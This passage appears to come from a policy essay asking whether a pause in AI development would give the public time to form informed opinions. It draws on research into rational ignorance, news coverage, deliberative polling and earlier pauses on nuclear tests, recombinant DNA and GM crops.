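Edelman used antitrust law as an example of symbolic reassurance. Hofstadter's figures support him for the first decades but fit the later period less well. Hofstadter thought that managers of large companies had by then learned to consider the Antitrust Division in everything they did. Edelman still maintained in 1973 that such laws gave consumers very little protection. Both could be right, because prosecutions may change how companies behave without lowering prices much.

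The Sherman Act shows that even a weak law can be useful later, because officials who want to act do not have to persuade a legislature to pass a new one. But that took almost fifty years and depended on a president appointing officials and judges who were willing to use the law, which the public could not have counted on.

### When a law passed at the peak is enough

A law needs little continuing public attention if it settles the main questions when it passes and gives somebody the means and the motive to enforce it. An example is a law that bans a named chemical from a fixed date, funds an agency to enforce the ban, and gives citizens the right to sue. Companies that have paid to replace the chemical may defend the ban, because a repeal would help competitors that had not.

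Public attention has to last longer when a law leaves the difficult decisions until later. The regulated companies will be present each time an agency decides what counts as "adequate" or a legislature renews the agency's budget. If nobody else is there, the decisions are likely to gradually shift in the companies' favour.

A detailed AI law could be out of date within a year or two because the models change so quickly. A more general law would last longer but leave more decisions to officials. Under the legislation Amodei has outlined, for example, somebody would have to judge whether each new model exceeded the permitted level of capability and whether its safeguards were good enough. Not everyone would have to follow these judgments, but independent evaluators would need a legal right to see the models, and campaign groups would need enough money to keep watching and enough public concern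 to call on when something went wrong.

A company's voluntary delay leaves no law or agency behind when training resumes, unless a government has created one in the meantime. The delay could make a law harder to pass if people believed the problem was under control and stopped asking for one. A government that wanted lasting rules would therefore do better to pass them while demand was high than to wait until the delay was over.

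## How long the public needs to form an informed opinion

Extra months help the public only if people use them to learn. Downs explained why most people wouldn't in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957).

### Why voters stay uninformed

Learning about a policy takes time, and because one vote almost never decides an election, a voter who studies the policy almost always ends up with the same government as one who doesn't. Economists call the choice to stay uninformed for this reason rational ignorance. Downs wrote that the individual "is motivated to shirk his share of the costs", in a passage quoted by DBx (2017) on the economics blog Cafe Hayek. OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections*, a textbook chapter, quotes a blunter version, that for a great many citizens rational behaviour "excludes any investment whatever in political information per se".

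A hypothetical example shows how little a voter gains from reading about AI policy. Suppose a better policy would be worth $10,000 to her, and 20 hours of reading would show her which candidate to choose. If her vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election, the reading is worth a tenth of a cent to her.

A slowdown in AI development would hardly change this. Her vote would be no more likely to decide anything, and she would still have to give up 20 hours of her evenings. She might need less time to keep up, because facts about AI would go out of date more slowly, but even one hour of her time is worth more than a tenth of a cent.

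The calculation assumes that she counts only her own benefit. If the policy were worth $100 to each of 300 million people and she cared about all of them equally, the same reading would be worth $3,000. Voters who think this way could take an interest in AI risk, since the worst outcomes would affect everyone. Cato Unbound's *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (2013) accepts that voters know very little but denies that their ignorance is rational. Someone who has never heard of a debate can't have weighed the effort of learning about it.

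People also learn things without setting out to. Someone who turns on the television for the football results may see a report about AI first, with almost no extra effort. Dyck, Moss and Zingales argue in *Media versus Special Interests* that commercial media can overcome rational ignorance by mixing political news with entertainment. Their evidence is the effect that "muckraking" magazines, which exposed corruption, had on voting in Congress in the early twentieth century.

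Snyder and Strömberg's *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* found a similar effect on voters' knowledge. American newspapers cover a member of Congress less when the member's district is a poor match for the area where the paper sells. The study used changes in district boundaries and found that people in places with less coverage were less likely to remember their representative's name and less able to describe or rate them. Readers don't draw the boundaries, so differences in their interest in politics are unlikely to explain the result.

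### What people learn from news coverage

In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Media Coverage on Policy-Specific Knowledge*, Barabas and Jerit (2009) measured how much Americans learned from ordinary news. They used 23 national surveys that asked about recent events, such as a president's proposals. For each question, they counted how often the right answer had appeared in reports from the Associated Press, *USA Today* and *CBS Evening News* in the six weeks before the survey.

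Each survey asked people several questions about one event, and some of the answers had received more coverage than others. Barabas and Jerit compared each person's answers with one another. A person's education and interest in politics are the same for every question, so they cannot explain why that person knew one answer but not another.

One 1997 survey asked about President Clinton's health care proposals. Two of them had received no coverage in the three outlets, and only 14% and 20% of people knew about them. By comparison, 71% knew about a proposal that had appeared in nine stories, and nearly 80% knew about one that had appeared in 18. Only the 316 people who passed an earlier filter question answered these items. This was also the most dramatic case in the study, and across all 113 comparisons, the better-covered answer had an average advantage of 15 percentage points.

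In the surveys that Barabas and Jerit looked at most closely, the first nine or so stories raised knowledge the most, and further coverage added little. Knowledge was also about 11 points higher when both newspapers and television had covered the subject, even after allowing for the number of stories. Heavy coverage that rarely reached the front page raised knowledge by 19.5 points, light front-page coverage by 20.6, and heavy front-page coverage by 34.4.

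Some answers may have been easier to guess than others. Many people would assume that a president wanted to extend health insurance to children, even if they hadn't read about it. Barabas and Jerit therefore looked at three cases in which pollsters had asked a new sample of people the same question a few months later. Between early June and early August 2001, the number of stories that explained a debate over patients' rights rose from 7 to 72, and correct answers rose from 24% to 46%.

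The other two gains were much smaller. In late 2003, President Bush signed into law a bill on prescription drugs for older Americans. The share of people who knew it had become law rose only from 23% in February 2004 to 31% in April, after dozens more news stories.

*Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared experiments that gave people information about Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects. The experiments increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes. The announcements had no detectable effect except among people exposed to news about them. An essay by an AI company's chief executive would probably also affect only the people exposed to news about it.

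Educated people also tend to learn more from the same coverage, a pattern researchers call the knowledge gap. Jerit, Barabas and Bolsen (2006), in *Citizens, Knowledge, and the Information Environment*, compared coverage of nearly 50 issues with what people knew about them. Education made a clear difference to what people knew on some issues and almost none on others. More coverage increased knowledge mainly among the most educated. The 2009 study also found that education mattered more when there were more stories.

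Suppose heavy coverage of an AI bill raises the share of graduates who understand it from 20% to 60%, and the share of other people from 10% to 30%. Both groups are better informed, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 30. News coverage during a slowdown could therefore raise the public's average knowledge while making that knowledge more unequal. Coverage can still help people with less schooling. In the 2009 study, moving from low to high coverage raised a person's chance of learning an answer by about 8 points, twice as much as moving from low to high education.

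### Yankelovich's path to public judgment

Someone can know what a bill contains and still have no settled view of it. The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich spent much of his career studying how people get from one to the other. Yankelovich (1992), in *How Public Opinion Really Works*, described seven stages:

1. People become aware of the issue.
2. They feel that somebody must do something about it urgently.
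3. They discover some of the choices.
4. They resist facing the trade-offs, a stage he called wishful thinking.
5. They weigh the choices against one another.
6. They accept a position intellectually.
7. They accept it morally and emotionally as well.

He called the third, fourth and fifth stages "working through", a term from psychology, because people have to deal with their feelings and conflicting values as well as the facts. He thought the news media were good at making people aware of a problem and that leaders and experts could draw up the choices, but that the public had to weigh those choices for itself.

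If people get that far, they reach what Yankelovich called public judgment. He gave three signs of it: people's views don't change at the slightest provocation, those views are consistent with one another, and people accept the consequences of what they favour. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Coming to Public Judgment*, he thought better information wouldn't be enough without a better process for forming views.

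Pollsters can repeat a question months later, mention the policy's drawbacks, or reword the question to check whether people answer consistently. The school bus driver who worries about AI might support a slowdown in June and oppose it in September. In Yankelovich's terms, she has reached the second stage, and perhaps the third.

Politicians can get into trouble by mistaking this early support for a settled view. In 1988, polls found that 69% of older Americans were deeply concerned about the cost of catastrophic illness and supported a programme to deal with it. Congress passed a law that limited what they paid in hospital and raised their Medicare premiums to fund it. Older Americans had not accepted the higher premiums, and Congress repealed the law about a year and a half later.

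Downs and Yankelovich both thought people found it hard to face the sacrifices needed to solve a problem. In Downs's cycle, people discover what a solution would require and then gradually lose interest. Yankelovich thought they could overcome their resistance and make a decision, especially if they had a say in what to give up. If both were right, public attention would tend to fall just when the hardest part of forming an opinion began.

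### How good the ten-year estimate is

Yankelovich wrote that public opinion on a complex issue takes "at least ten years" to develop. In 1992 he expected Americans to need "many years and many crises" before they fully accepted limits on health care.

The evidence for the ten-year estimate is thin. His article doesn't list issues with the dates when the public entered and left each stage, or explain how complex an issue has to be for the estimate to apply. His main example of a mature opinion is American support for an active role in the world, which he traced back to the isolationism of the years before the Second World War. That change took about half a century, and his account doesn't show when in that period people made up their minds.

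Yankelovich's best figure comes from his own firm's surveys of older Americans. The share who had doubts about always using every possible treatment to prolong a dying patient's life rose from 40% to 64% in five years. This suggests that opinion on a painful subject can change a lot in less than ten years. But he thought these people had only just begun to weigh the choices, and the figures don't show whether any individual's view was stable.

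The stages are also uncertain. Yankelovich admitted that wishful thinking and weighing the choices overlap in practice, and that the choices on some issues are clear almost immediately. His ten-year estimate is best read as an experienced pollster's impression that opinion takes years rather than months to settle. The British climate surveys described earlier loosely fit that impression, since Evensen and colleagues thought climate change had become a lasting concern over the decade after 2008.

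### Whether deliberation lasts

Organisers can try to help people form an informed opinion faster by giving them time, balanced information and somebody to argue with. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a questionnaire, discusses the subject in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the questionnaire again. The method avoids the problem of rational ignorance because a participant has much more influence in a group of a dozen than as one voter among millions.

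Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed the participants in a large deliberative poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questionnaires but didn't attend.

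Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. Democrats and Republicans started out extremely divided on 26 of them, and by the end of the weekend they had moved significantly closer together on 20 of those. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, including those among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The control group's views hardly changed.

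By July 2020, ten months later, participants' views had moved much of the way back. Their average score on the 26 proposals still differed from its starting point, but the researchers found no lasting effect after adjusting for changes in the control group. According to a PolicyEd summary from the same project, participants' feelings about the other party had mostly gone back too.

Participants' interest in politics lasted better than their policy views. They followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group did and were more likely to think their own opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Their scores had not risen by the end of the weekend in Dallas, so they must have learned this in the following months. The effects were generally largest among people with moderate views, who had tended to be less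 engaged at the start.

In October 2020 the participants also planned to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". The wider margin means that about 12 more people in every 100 had chosen Biden over Trump, but their analysis traces only about 2 of those 12 to the change in policy views over the weekend, so most of the difference remains unexplained. People who will give up a weekend to discuss politics with strangers may also differ from the control group in ways that the surveys did not measure.

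The views people formed in Dallas were not stable enough to count as public judgment by Yankelovich's test. Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter if the purpose is to advise a government, which can use the results while they are fresh. That is a good answer for a minister who needs advice in the same month, but it is less helpful if the participants will vote on the subject a year later.

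The result might be different for AI risk. Party loyalties were already strong on the 26 proposals, and the participants went home to a bitter election campaign. A view on AI might last longer if neither party was campaigning against it. It might also be weaker, because many people would have had no opinion on the subject before the weekend.

### Deliberative polls on AI

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran a deliberative poll with Meta in November 2025, in which 319 Americans met online to discuss glasses with built-in AI, a product that Meta sells. A control group completed only the surveys.

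Fewer people answered "don't know" after the discussions. When asked whether the glasses should record whatever they choose without asking the wearer, the share who answered "don't know" fell from 13.3% to 3.9%. Opposition rose by 18 points, from 54.7% to 72.7%, while support fell by only 2.2 points. Most of the rise in opposition therefore matches the fall in "don't know" and middle-of-the-scale answers, which suggests that many people were forming an opinion for the first time. Support for having no rules at all on using the glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%.

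A fall in "don't know" answers shows that people became more willing to take a position, but they may not have become better informed. The second survey also came straight after the event, so it can't show how long the new opinions lasted.

After learning about AI, more participants thought it had a positive effect on their lives (47.2%, up from 38.2%). The share also rose in all nine of the earlier national samples, from 2023 and 2024, that the lab compares. These events dealt with products such as chatbots and AI agents, and Meta helped to organise them, so they are a poor guide to what people would conclude after a weekend discussing loss of control. Still, they suggest that a better-informed public would not necessarily want a slowdown.

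Other recent events also covered everyday uses of AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event where 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), they were cautious about using agents for risky medical or financial tasks but more open to it if a person had to give final approval. Neither event asked people to choose between faster and slower development of frontier AI.

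### Learning time and attention time

People can learn a fact or change their minds quickly, but settled opinions seem to take far longer to form than a burst of attention lasts.

| Change | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extra online discussion after a group of news articles disappears | About 6 days | Experiment by King and colleagues |
| The share of people who know what a debate is about nearly doubles | About 2 months | Barabas and Jerit, their largest gain over time |
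| People change their policy views through intensive discussion | A long weekend | Fishkin and colleagues |
| Those changes largely disappear | Within 10 months | Fishkin and colleagues |
| The public reaches a settled judgment on a complex issue | At least 10 years | Yankelovich, an estimate without supporting data |

A six-week pause is long enough for many people to learn one or two facts, such as why a company has delayed its next model, if both newspapers and television cover the story prominently. Most of that coverage would probably come in the first days. Some public attention would probably last until the end of the pause, but six weeks is far too short for the public to work through what it would give up for a longer slowdown.

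Six months would give people more time, but most of the initial attention would be gone. In the earlier invented example of decay, only about 8 of the first 100 points remained after 26 weeks. People would need new events or decisions to keep learning from the news. They might also forget some of what they had learned. Barabas and Jerit found somewhat smaller gains for events more than a month old, although that evidence is weak.

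A government could use six months to organise public discussion, as Britain did with its GM Nation debate on genetically modified crops in 2003. If Congress planned to vote on an AI law in the sixth month, it would be safer to hold the discussions in the fifth month than in the first, in case participants' new views fade. Nobody asked the Dallas participants about the 26 proposals between the end of the weekend and the following July, so their new views may have lasted eight months or only a few weeks.

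A pause of several years comes closer to the minimum of ten years that Yankelovich thought people needed, and some of that time has already passed. Many people first took an interest in AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ten years from then would be late 2032, so a pause that began in 2027 would have to last more than five years to reach his minimum.

No single burst of attention would last that long, but people don't have to think about an issue continuously to form a view of it. They could learn a little from each accident, each bill in Congress and each new system at work, if they remembered enough from one to the next. America in One Room suggests that the habit of following public affairs can last a year even when particular opinions do not. People with that habit would be more likely to notice when AI returned to the news, and during a slowdown more of what they already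 knew would still be true.

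## What happened to public attention during earlier pauses

Governments, companies and scientists have paused nuclear weapons tests, genetic engineering in laboratories and genetically modified crops, usually to study the dangers or agree on rules. The pauses lasted from about seven months to more than twenty years, and the public stayed interested during some of them.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

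In the 1950s, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs above ground, spreading radioactive fallout around the world. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how American tests in 1954 brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. American magazines published many more articles about nuclear weapons that year than before. In 1957, campaigners founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which had about 25,000 members and more than a hundred chapters by mid-1958, according to EBSCO.

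The three countries stopped testing that autumn, when they began talks on a permanent ban. President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year at a time. From the beginning of 1960 the American moratorium had no end date, but the United States promised to announce any new tests in advance. No inspectors checked for cheating. The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union started testing again on 1 September 1961.

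In *The Peace Movement in America*, published in the last year of the moratorium, Glazer (1961) argued that testing "gradually lost its immediacy" as an issue once the explosions stopped. Most of SANE's early publicity had been about contaminated food and genetic damage, and ending the tests was a simple demand. Nuclear war was a much greater danger, but campaigners had no equally simple demand that would prevent it.

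Other evidence suggests that Americans remained very worried about nuclear weapons during the testing moratorium. Fallout from earlier explosions was still falling, and in 1959 radioactive strontium-90 began to show up in wheat and milk. The *Saturday Evening Post* ran a two-part article called "Fallout: The Silent Killer". In a poll that year, 64% of Americans listed war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. In May 1960, about 18 months into the moratorium, SANE filled Madison Square Garden in New York with a paying audience.

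Glazer could still be right about the tests. The moratorium stopped the explosions, but both sides kept building weapons and were developing missiles that could reach any city in minutes. People may have thought less about testing and more about war.

SANE did weaken after the rally, but for a different reason. Senator Thomas Dodd accused it of letting Communists in, and its leaders responded by making the local groups in New York apply for new charters that barred Communists. Glazer estimated that about 25 of perhaps 50 groups refused or would refuse. Students broke away and started their own organisations. In 1961, a new group, Women Strike for Peace, organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in sixty cities. SANE's membership was therefore a poor measure of public interest, since it would have made this quarrel look like apathy.

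Public alarm surged around the end of the moratorium, though part of the surge had begun earlier. In July 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, President Kennedy urged Americans on television to prepare for nuclear war. According to American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961*, a "tidal wave" of requests for information followed, and officials gave out 22 million copies of a booklet on family shelters. The Soviet tests came weeks after the speech. Time's *Two Kinds of Test* reports that West Germany and Britain then made plans to distribute powdered milk to children if fresh milk became dangerously radioactive.

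Late in 1959, a year into the testing moratorium, 77% of Americans wanted it to continue. But fear of nuclear war didn't necessarily turn people against testing. Boyer notes that opposition to tests tended to shrink when relations with the Soviet Union got worse. *A Man of Vigilance* (The Harvard Crimson, November 1961), a sarcastic editorial about New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, complained that he was calling for new tests in the atmosphere and that protest against them was negligible in most of the country.

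### After the Partial Test Ban Treaty

In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the US Senate approved the following month. It permanently banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but both superpowers could go on testing underground. For most people, the treaty still paused the part of the arms race that they could see and worry about.

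Public attention then fell quickly. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that Americans had stopped their "frantic search for solutions" and turned to other things. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates a few years earlier, drew only 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. By 1965, according to Boyer, the share of Americans who listed war as the most urgent problem had dropped from 64% to 16%.

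Those two percentages are less precise than they look. Boyer cites two books for them, one about Americans' hopes and fears and the other a collection of Gallup polls. If pollsters asked people in 1959 what they feared and in 1965 what the country's main problem was, part of the drop comes from the change of question. The date of the 16% figure is also uncertain, because the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* gives it for 1964. But evidence from magazines, student groups and people who followed the subject for a living also shows a decline, so it is hard to doubt that attention fell sharply.

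Boyer considered two popular explanations and found them too general. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought people became numb to a danger too terrible to think about. Others blamed the influence of the armed forces and weapons companies. Neither explains why Americans paid attention in 1960 but not in 1966, since the bombs and the companies were there in both years. Boyer therefore looked for what had changed between those years.

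One reason public attention to nuclear weapons faded after the 1963 test ban treaty was that people thought the danger had fallen. The treaty followed the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis, and relations between the superpowers were improving. Even Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the new student left, cited the treaty in a 1963 manifesto as evidence that the government wanted to avoid nuclear war. It then put its effort into poverty and American foreign policy. The reassurance was partly symbolic, because the arms race continued. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, although the comparison is a little unfair because nearly three of the earlier years fell within a testing moratorium.

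Nuclear testing had also moved underground, so television had no explosions to show and much less fallout got into milk. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that missiles in silos "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled". Films and novels about nuclear war became rare, which removed another reminder of the danger.

Boyer gives two more reasons that have little to do with the treaty. One was the enthusiasm for nuclear power, which improved the atom's image. The other was that nuclear strategy had become a specialist subject that ordinary people found very hard to follow. Its best-known idea, deterrence, was comforting because it implied that both sides could keep their weapons forever without using them.

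His last explanation is the Vietnam War and the protest movement around it. In a 1969 Gallup poll that let people name two or three problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war. When SANE's board met in July 1966, disarmament was ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. Three years later the organisation dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

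Vietnam probably kept attention low, but the dates make it a poor explanation for the start of the decline. Rabinowitch noticed the change more than a year before the United States greatly expanded the war in February 1965, though a few activists switched early, including a student group in Wisconsin that dropped disarmament for Vietnam in the autumn of 1963. Attention was also slow to recover after the war ended in 1975, and writers were still complaining about public apathy over nuclear weapons in 1976. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some campaigners were exhausted after ten years, which could have happened without the treaty or the war.

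Public attention to nuclear weapons stayed high after above-ground tests stopped in 1958 but collapsed after they stopped again in 1963, so an end to the explosions can't be enough to make people lose interest. The 1958 moratorium was fragile, and the Berlin crisis and new missiles kept people frightened, while the 1963 treaty was permanent and came with better US-Soviet relations. Two episodes are too few to show how much of the collapse was due to the treaty itself.

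People learned less from this attention than campaigners had hoped. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) used more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988 to study American opinion on arms control. Almost everyone had heard of the main nuclear issues, but very few knew any details. People were about twice as likely to know about the weapons as about the negotiations or agreements to limit them. In a WGBH television discussion, a professor named Livingston complained that the press had dwelt on disagreements about fallout and missed the main point.

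Graham also found that public opinion on arms control stayed fairly stable, even though attention to nuclear weapons came in short bursts. Researchers later found the same pattern during the pandemic, when attention to climate change fell but concern about it held fairly steady.

### The nuclear freeze campaign

Public attention to nuclear weapons returned at the end of the 1970s. Peace Magazine attributes this to radioactive leaks from nuclear power plants, worse relations with the Soviet Union and the end of the Vietnam War, which freed peace groups to work on other issues. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short appeal for both superpowers to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people rallied in New York in support of the idea. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the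 next year.

The nuclear freeze campaign never won a freeze, so it shows how public attention can rise and fall without a pause. When the superpowers resumed arms talks in March 1985, almost three years had passed since the campaign's largest rally, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, had just won 49 of 50 states. The talks gave people a reason to think that leaders were dealing with the problem, but the campaign had probably already peaked.

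The freeze had broad support, but few people acted on it. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that 77% of Americans favoured a freeze by both sides, with little difference by sex, income or age. Most expected to die if a nuclear war came, but they seldom worried about it and did nothing about it, not even sign a petition. Fiske found no sign that people expected their own actions to have any effect, and Downs gave much the same reason for voters' ignorance.

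An organisation survived after the crowds stopped gathering. In 1987, several years later, SANE merged with the freeze campaign to form a group with 170,000 members and more than 240 local branches, according to Katz in *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*. Its membership was nearly seven times that of SANE in 1958.

### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge review board

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The experiments included inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria, and the group feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with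 suitable precautions after a pause of about seven months.

The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments began without much public alarm, and ordinary citizens had no part in ending it. Public attention came afterwards. The National Library of Medicine credits the Asilomar conference with bringing the possible dangers to public notice, and the city governments of Berkeley, San Diego and Cambridge, Massachusetts then tried to regulate the research at local universities.

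The public debate over recombinant DNA research went furthest in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the research, and a local weekly newspaper published an exposé. Crowds filled City Hall for the city council's first public hearing on 23 June, the same day that the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, released national safety guidelines. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, high school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land is Your Land", and one official came dressed as the American flag.

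Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier classes of experiment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports. The council also set up a review board of local residents. *Research Monitored* (La Vergne, 1976) reports that the vote made national news.

The board had seven citizen members, including a nurse who was also a nun, a physician and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. None had experience in biological research. Cambridge Day reports that they met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing the arguments on both sides. They all agreed that the research should go ahead with safeguards.

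The council extended the moratorium by three months while the board worked. In January 1977 Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who opposed the research, asked for another 90 days, and the council gave him 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. That made about seven months in total, although The Harvard Crimson's *Town Gown Relations* put it at nine. The council then accepted the board's advice over Vellucci's objections. Gizmodo calls Cambridge the first city to regulate the manipulation of DNA. Its rules were stricter than the national guidelines, requiring safety training and a place for laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the work.

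Cambridge is the most encouraging of these cases for anyone who wants a pause to produce informed opinion. Seven people with no background in the subject learned enough in four months to reach a shared view and accept its drawbacks. The council acted on that view while it was fresh, which avoided the problem that undid the Dallas voters' new opinions. But the board had only seven members, and even a packed hall held a very small part of the city. The crowds and headlines show that other residents were interested, but not that they learned anything.

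The city also lost Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist who later developed important methods for isolating genes. He moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the dispute.

Local circumstances could explain much of the interest, and a town without them might have ignored the same laboratory. Vellucci, the mayor, had been fighting Harvard for years, and many residents already resented the university. An activist group of scientists called Science for the People had helped start the argument, and two Harvard biologists, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, spoke against the research.

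Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, and none became law. Scientists lobbied hard against the stricter ones. New evidence also suggested that the weakened bacteria they used were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, and the feared accidents didn't happen. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the best-known bill, withdrew his support for it in 1977. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines soon afterwards.

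National interest in the subject faded over the same period. People had good reason to turn to other things because the danger looked smaller than before, whereas attention to nuclear weapons had fallen while the arsenals grew. There was no new federal law, but Cambridge had an ordinance and a permanent citizens' committee on biohazards, and the city continued to follow the work. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that the committee met in December 1977 to hear three former members of the review board suggest how to monitor the laboratories.

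### Genetically modified crops in Europe

From October 1998 until May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops. A group of member governments announced that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients, but no law required the moratorium. It ended after those rules came into force, when the European Commission allowed imports of a type of GM sweet corn.

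Europeans were already uneasy about GM food when the moratorium began. GM soya from the United States had started to arrive in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Many people no longer trusted officials who told them that food was safe, so it is difficult to credit the moratorium with the attention that followed. Companies also kept applying for approvals, so governments kept having to return to the subject. In 2003, the moratorium's fifth year, the United States complained about it to the World Trade Organization, which gave reporters a new conflict to cover.

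Britain had its own pause within the European one. The industry agreed not to grow GM crops commercially until the government had finished large field trials, which ran from 1999 to 2003 and measured the crops' effect on farmland wildlife. Campaigners dug up some of the trial crops. Twenty-eight Greenpeace activists, including a member of the House of Lords, went to court for criminal damage to a field of maize, and their case was more newsworthy than the field trials themselves. A jury acquitted them in 2000.

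In the summer of 2003 the government also paid for a national debate called GM Nation. According to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, who evaluated it, the government had promised to take the findings into account when it decided whether farmers could grow the crops. People held between 400 and 700 meetings around the country. The organisers received about 37,000 feedback forms and almost 3 million website hits, according to The Open University. These are respectable numbers for a subject that had been in the news for years, but one person can account for many website hits, and the forms came from well under 0.1% of the population.

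The participants were strongly opposed to GM crops. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, published by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, reports that 54% of the people who returned forms never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain and that 86% were not happy to eat GM food. The evaluators suspected that people with strong views had been more likely to take part, so they commissioned a separate survey from the polling firm MORI. That survey found that only 36% of the public opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The gap is large enough to matter, even though the questions differed and the figures are not exactly comparable.

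The MORI survey of 1,363 people shortly after the debate also found that many people were both worried and hopeful about GM crops, which a yes-or-no vote would not show. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, while 45% thought GM crops could benefit consumers and 56% thought they could benefit developing countries.

Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) reports one of the main conclusions of the UK debate on GMOs, that people's attitudes hardened and their concerns grew as they engaged more with the subject. The simplest explanation is that opponents were keener to read about it. To check, the organisers also ran ten discussion groups that excluded people who already knew a lot or had been involved in the controversy, and each group met at the beginning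 and end of the consultation. Ten groups are too few to measure the effect precisely, but they are better evidence about learning than the forms, which volunteers filled in only once. At the Stanford events on AI products, learning made people more positive, so more information evidently does not always push opinion in the same direction.

Many participants also thought the exercise was pointless. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes the organisers' report, which described a suspicion that the debate was "only a camouflage" and that the government had already made up its mind. People who believe this have little reason to study the subject, even if the government promises to listen. One evaluator said such a debate needed more careful design, less hurry and probably more money.

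In March 2004 the government approved only GM maize, with conditions, because the trials had found that it was better for wildlife than ordinary maize, while GM beet and spring oilseed rape were worse than their ordinary equivalents. Bayer, the company behind the maize, dropped it within weeks, and British farmers have still not grown GM crops commercially. The decision settled the immediate question, and protesters no longer had a harvest to oppose.

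In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters backed a five-year ban on growing GM crops commercially, although scientists could still run field trials. A national research programme studied the risks and benefits during the ban and reported in 2012 that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment. Parliament still extended the ban, as it has each time the ban was about to expire, and the ban has now lasted more than twenty years.

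Supporters can point out that the crops offered little to Swiss farmers and that shoppers didn't want them. Critics can reply that a pause to gather evidence should end when the evidence comes in. We can't tell from either argument how much attention the public was paying. The renewals show when politicians had to discuss GM crops, but a parliament can renew a familiar ban with hardly anyone noticing. Extending it may even be the easiest choice when few people care, because nobody loses a product they are used to.

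### End dates, decisions and opponents

The pauses differed in whether people knew when they would end, whether a public decision was still to come, and whether anyone prominent opposed them.

| Pause | End date | Public decision | Visible opponents of the pause | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | A year at first, then none | Treaty talks, with no vote planned | Politicians who wanted new tests | Moved from fallout to war, and stayed high |
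| Test ban treaty, from 1963 | None | Senate vote before it took effect | Few once testing moved underground | Fell sharply within about two years |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A conference the following February | None, as scientists decided | Few at first | Rose afterwards |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | Three months, extended twice | City council vote | Harvard and many of its scientists | High at the start, with crowded hearings |
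| EU crop approvals, 1998–2004 | None | New EU laws | Biotechnology companies and the US government | Revived by disputes |
| British GM crops, 1999–2004 | The end of the field trials | Government decision after a national debate | Biotechnology companies | Thousands took part in the last year |
| Swiss GM crops, since 2005 | Fixed, then renewed | Referendum, then votes in Parliament | Some scientists and seed companies | Uncertain between votes |

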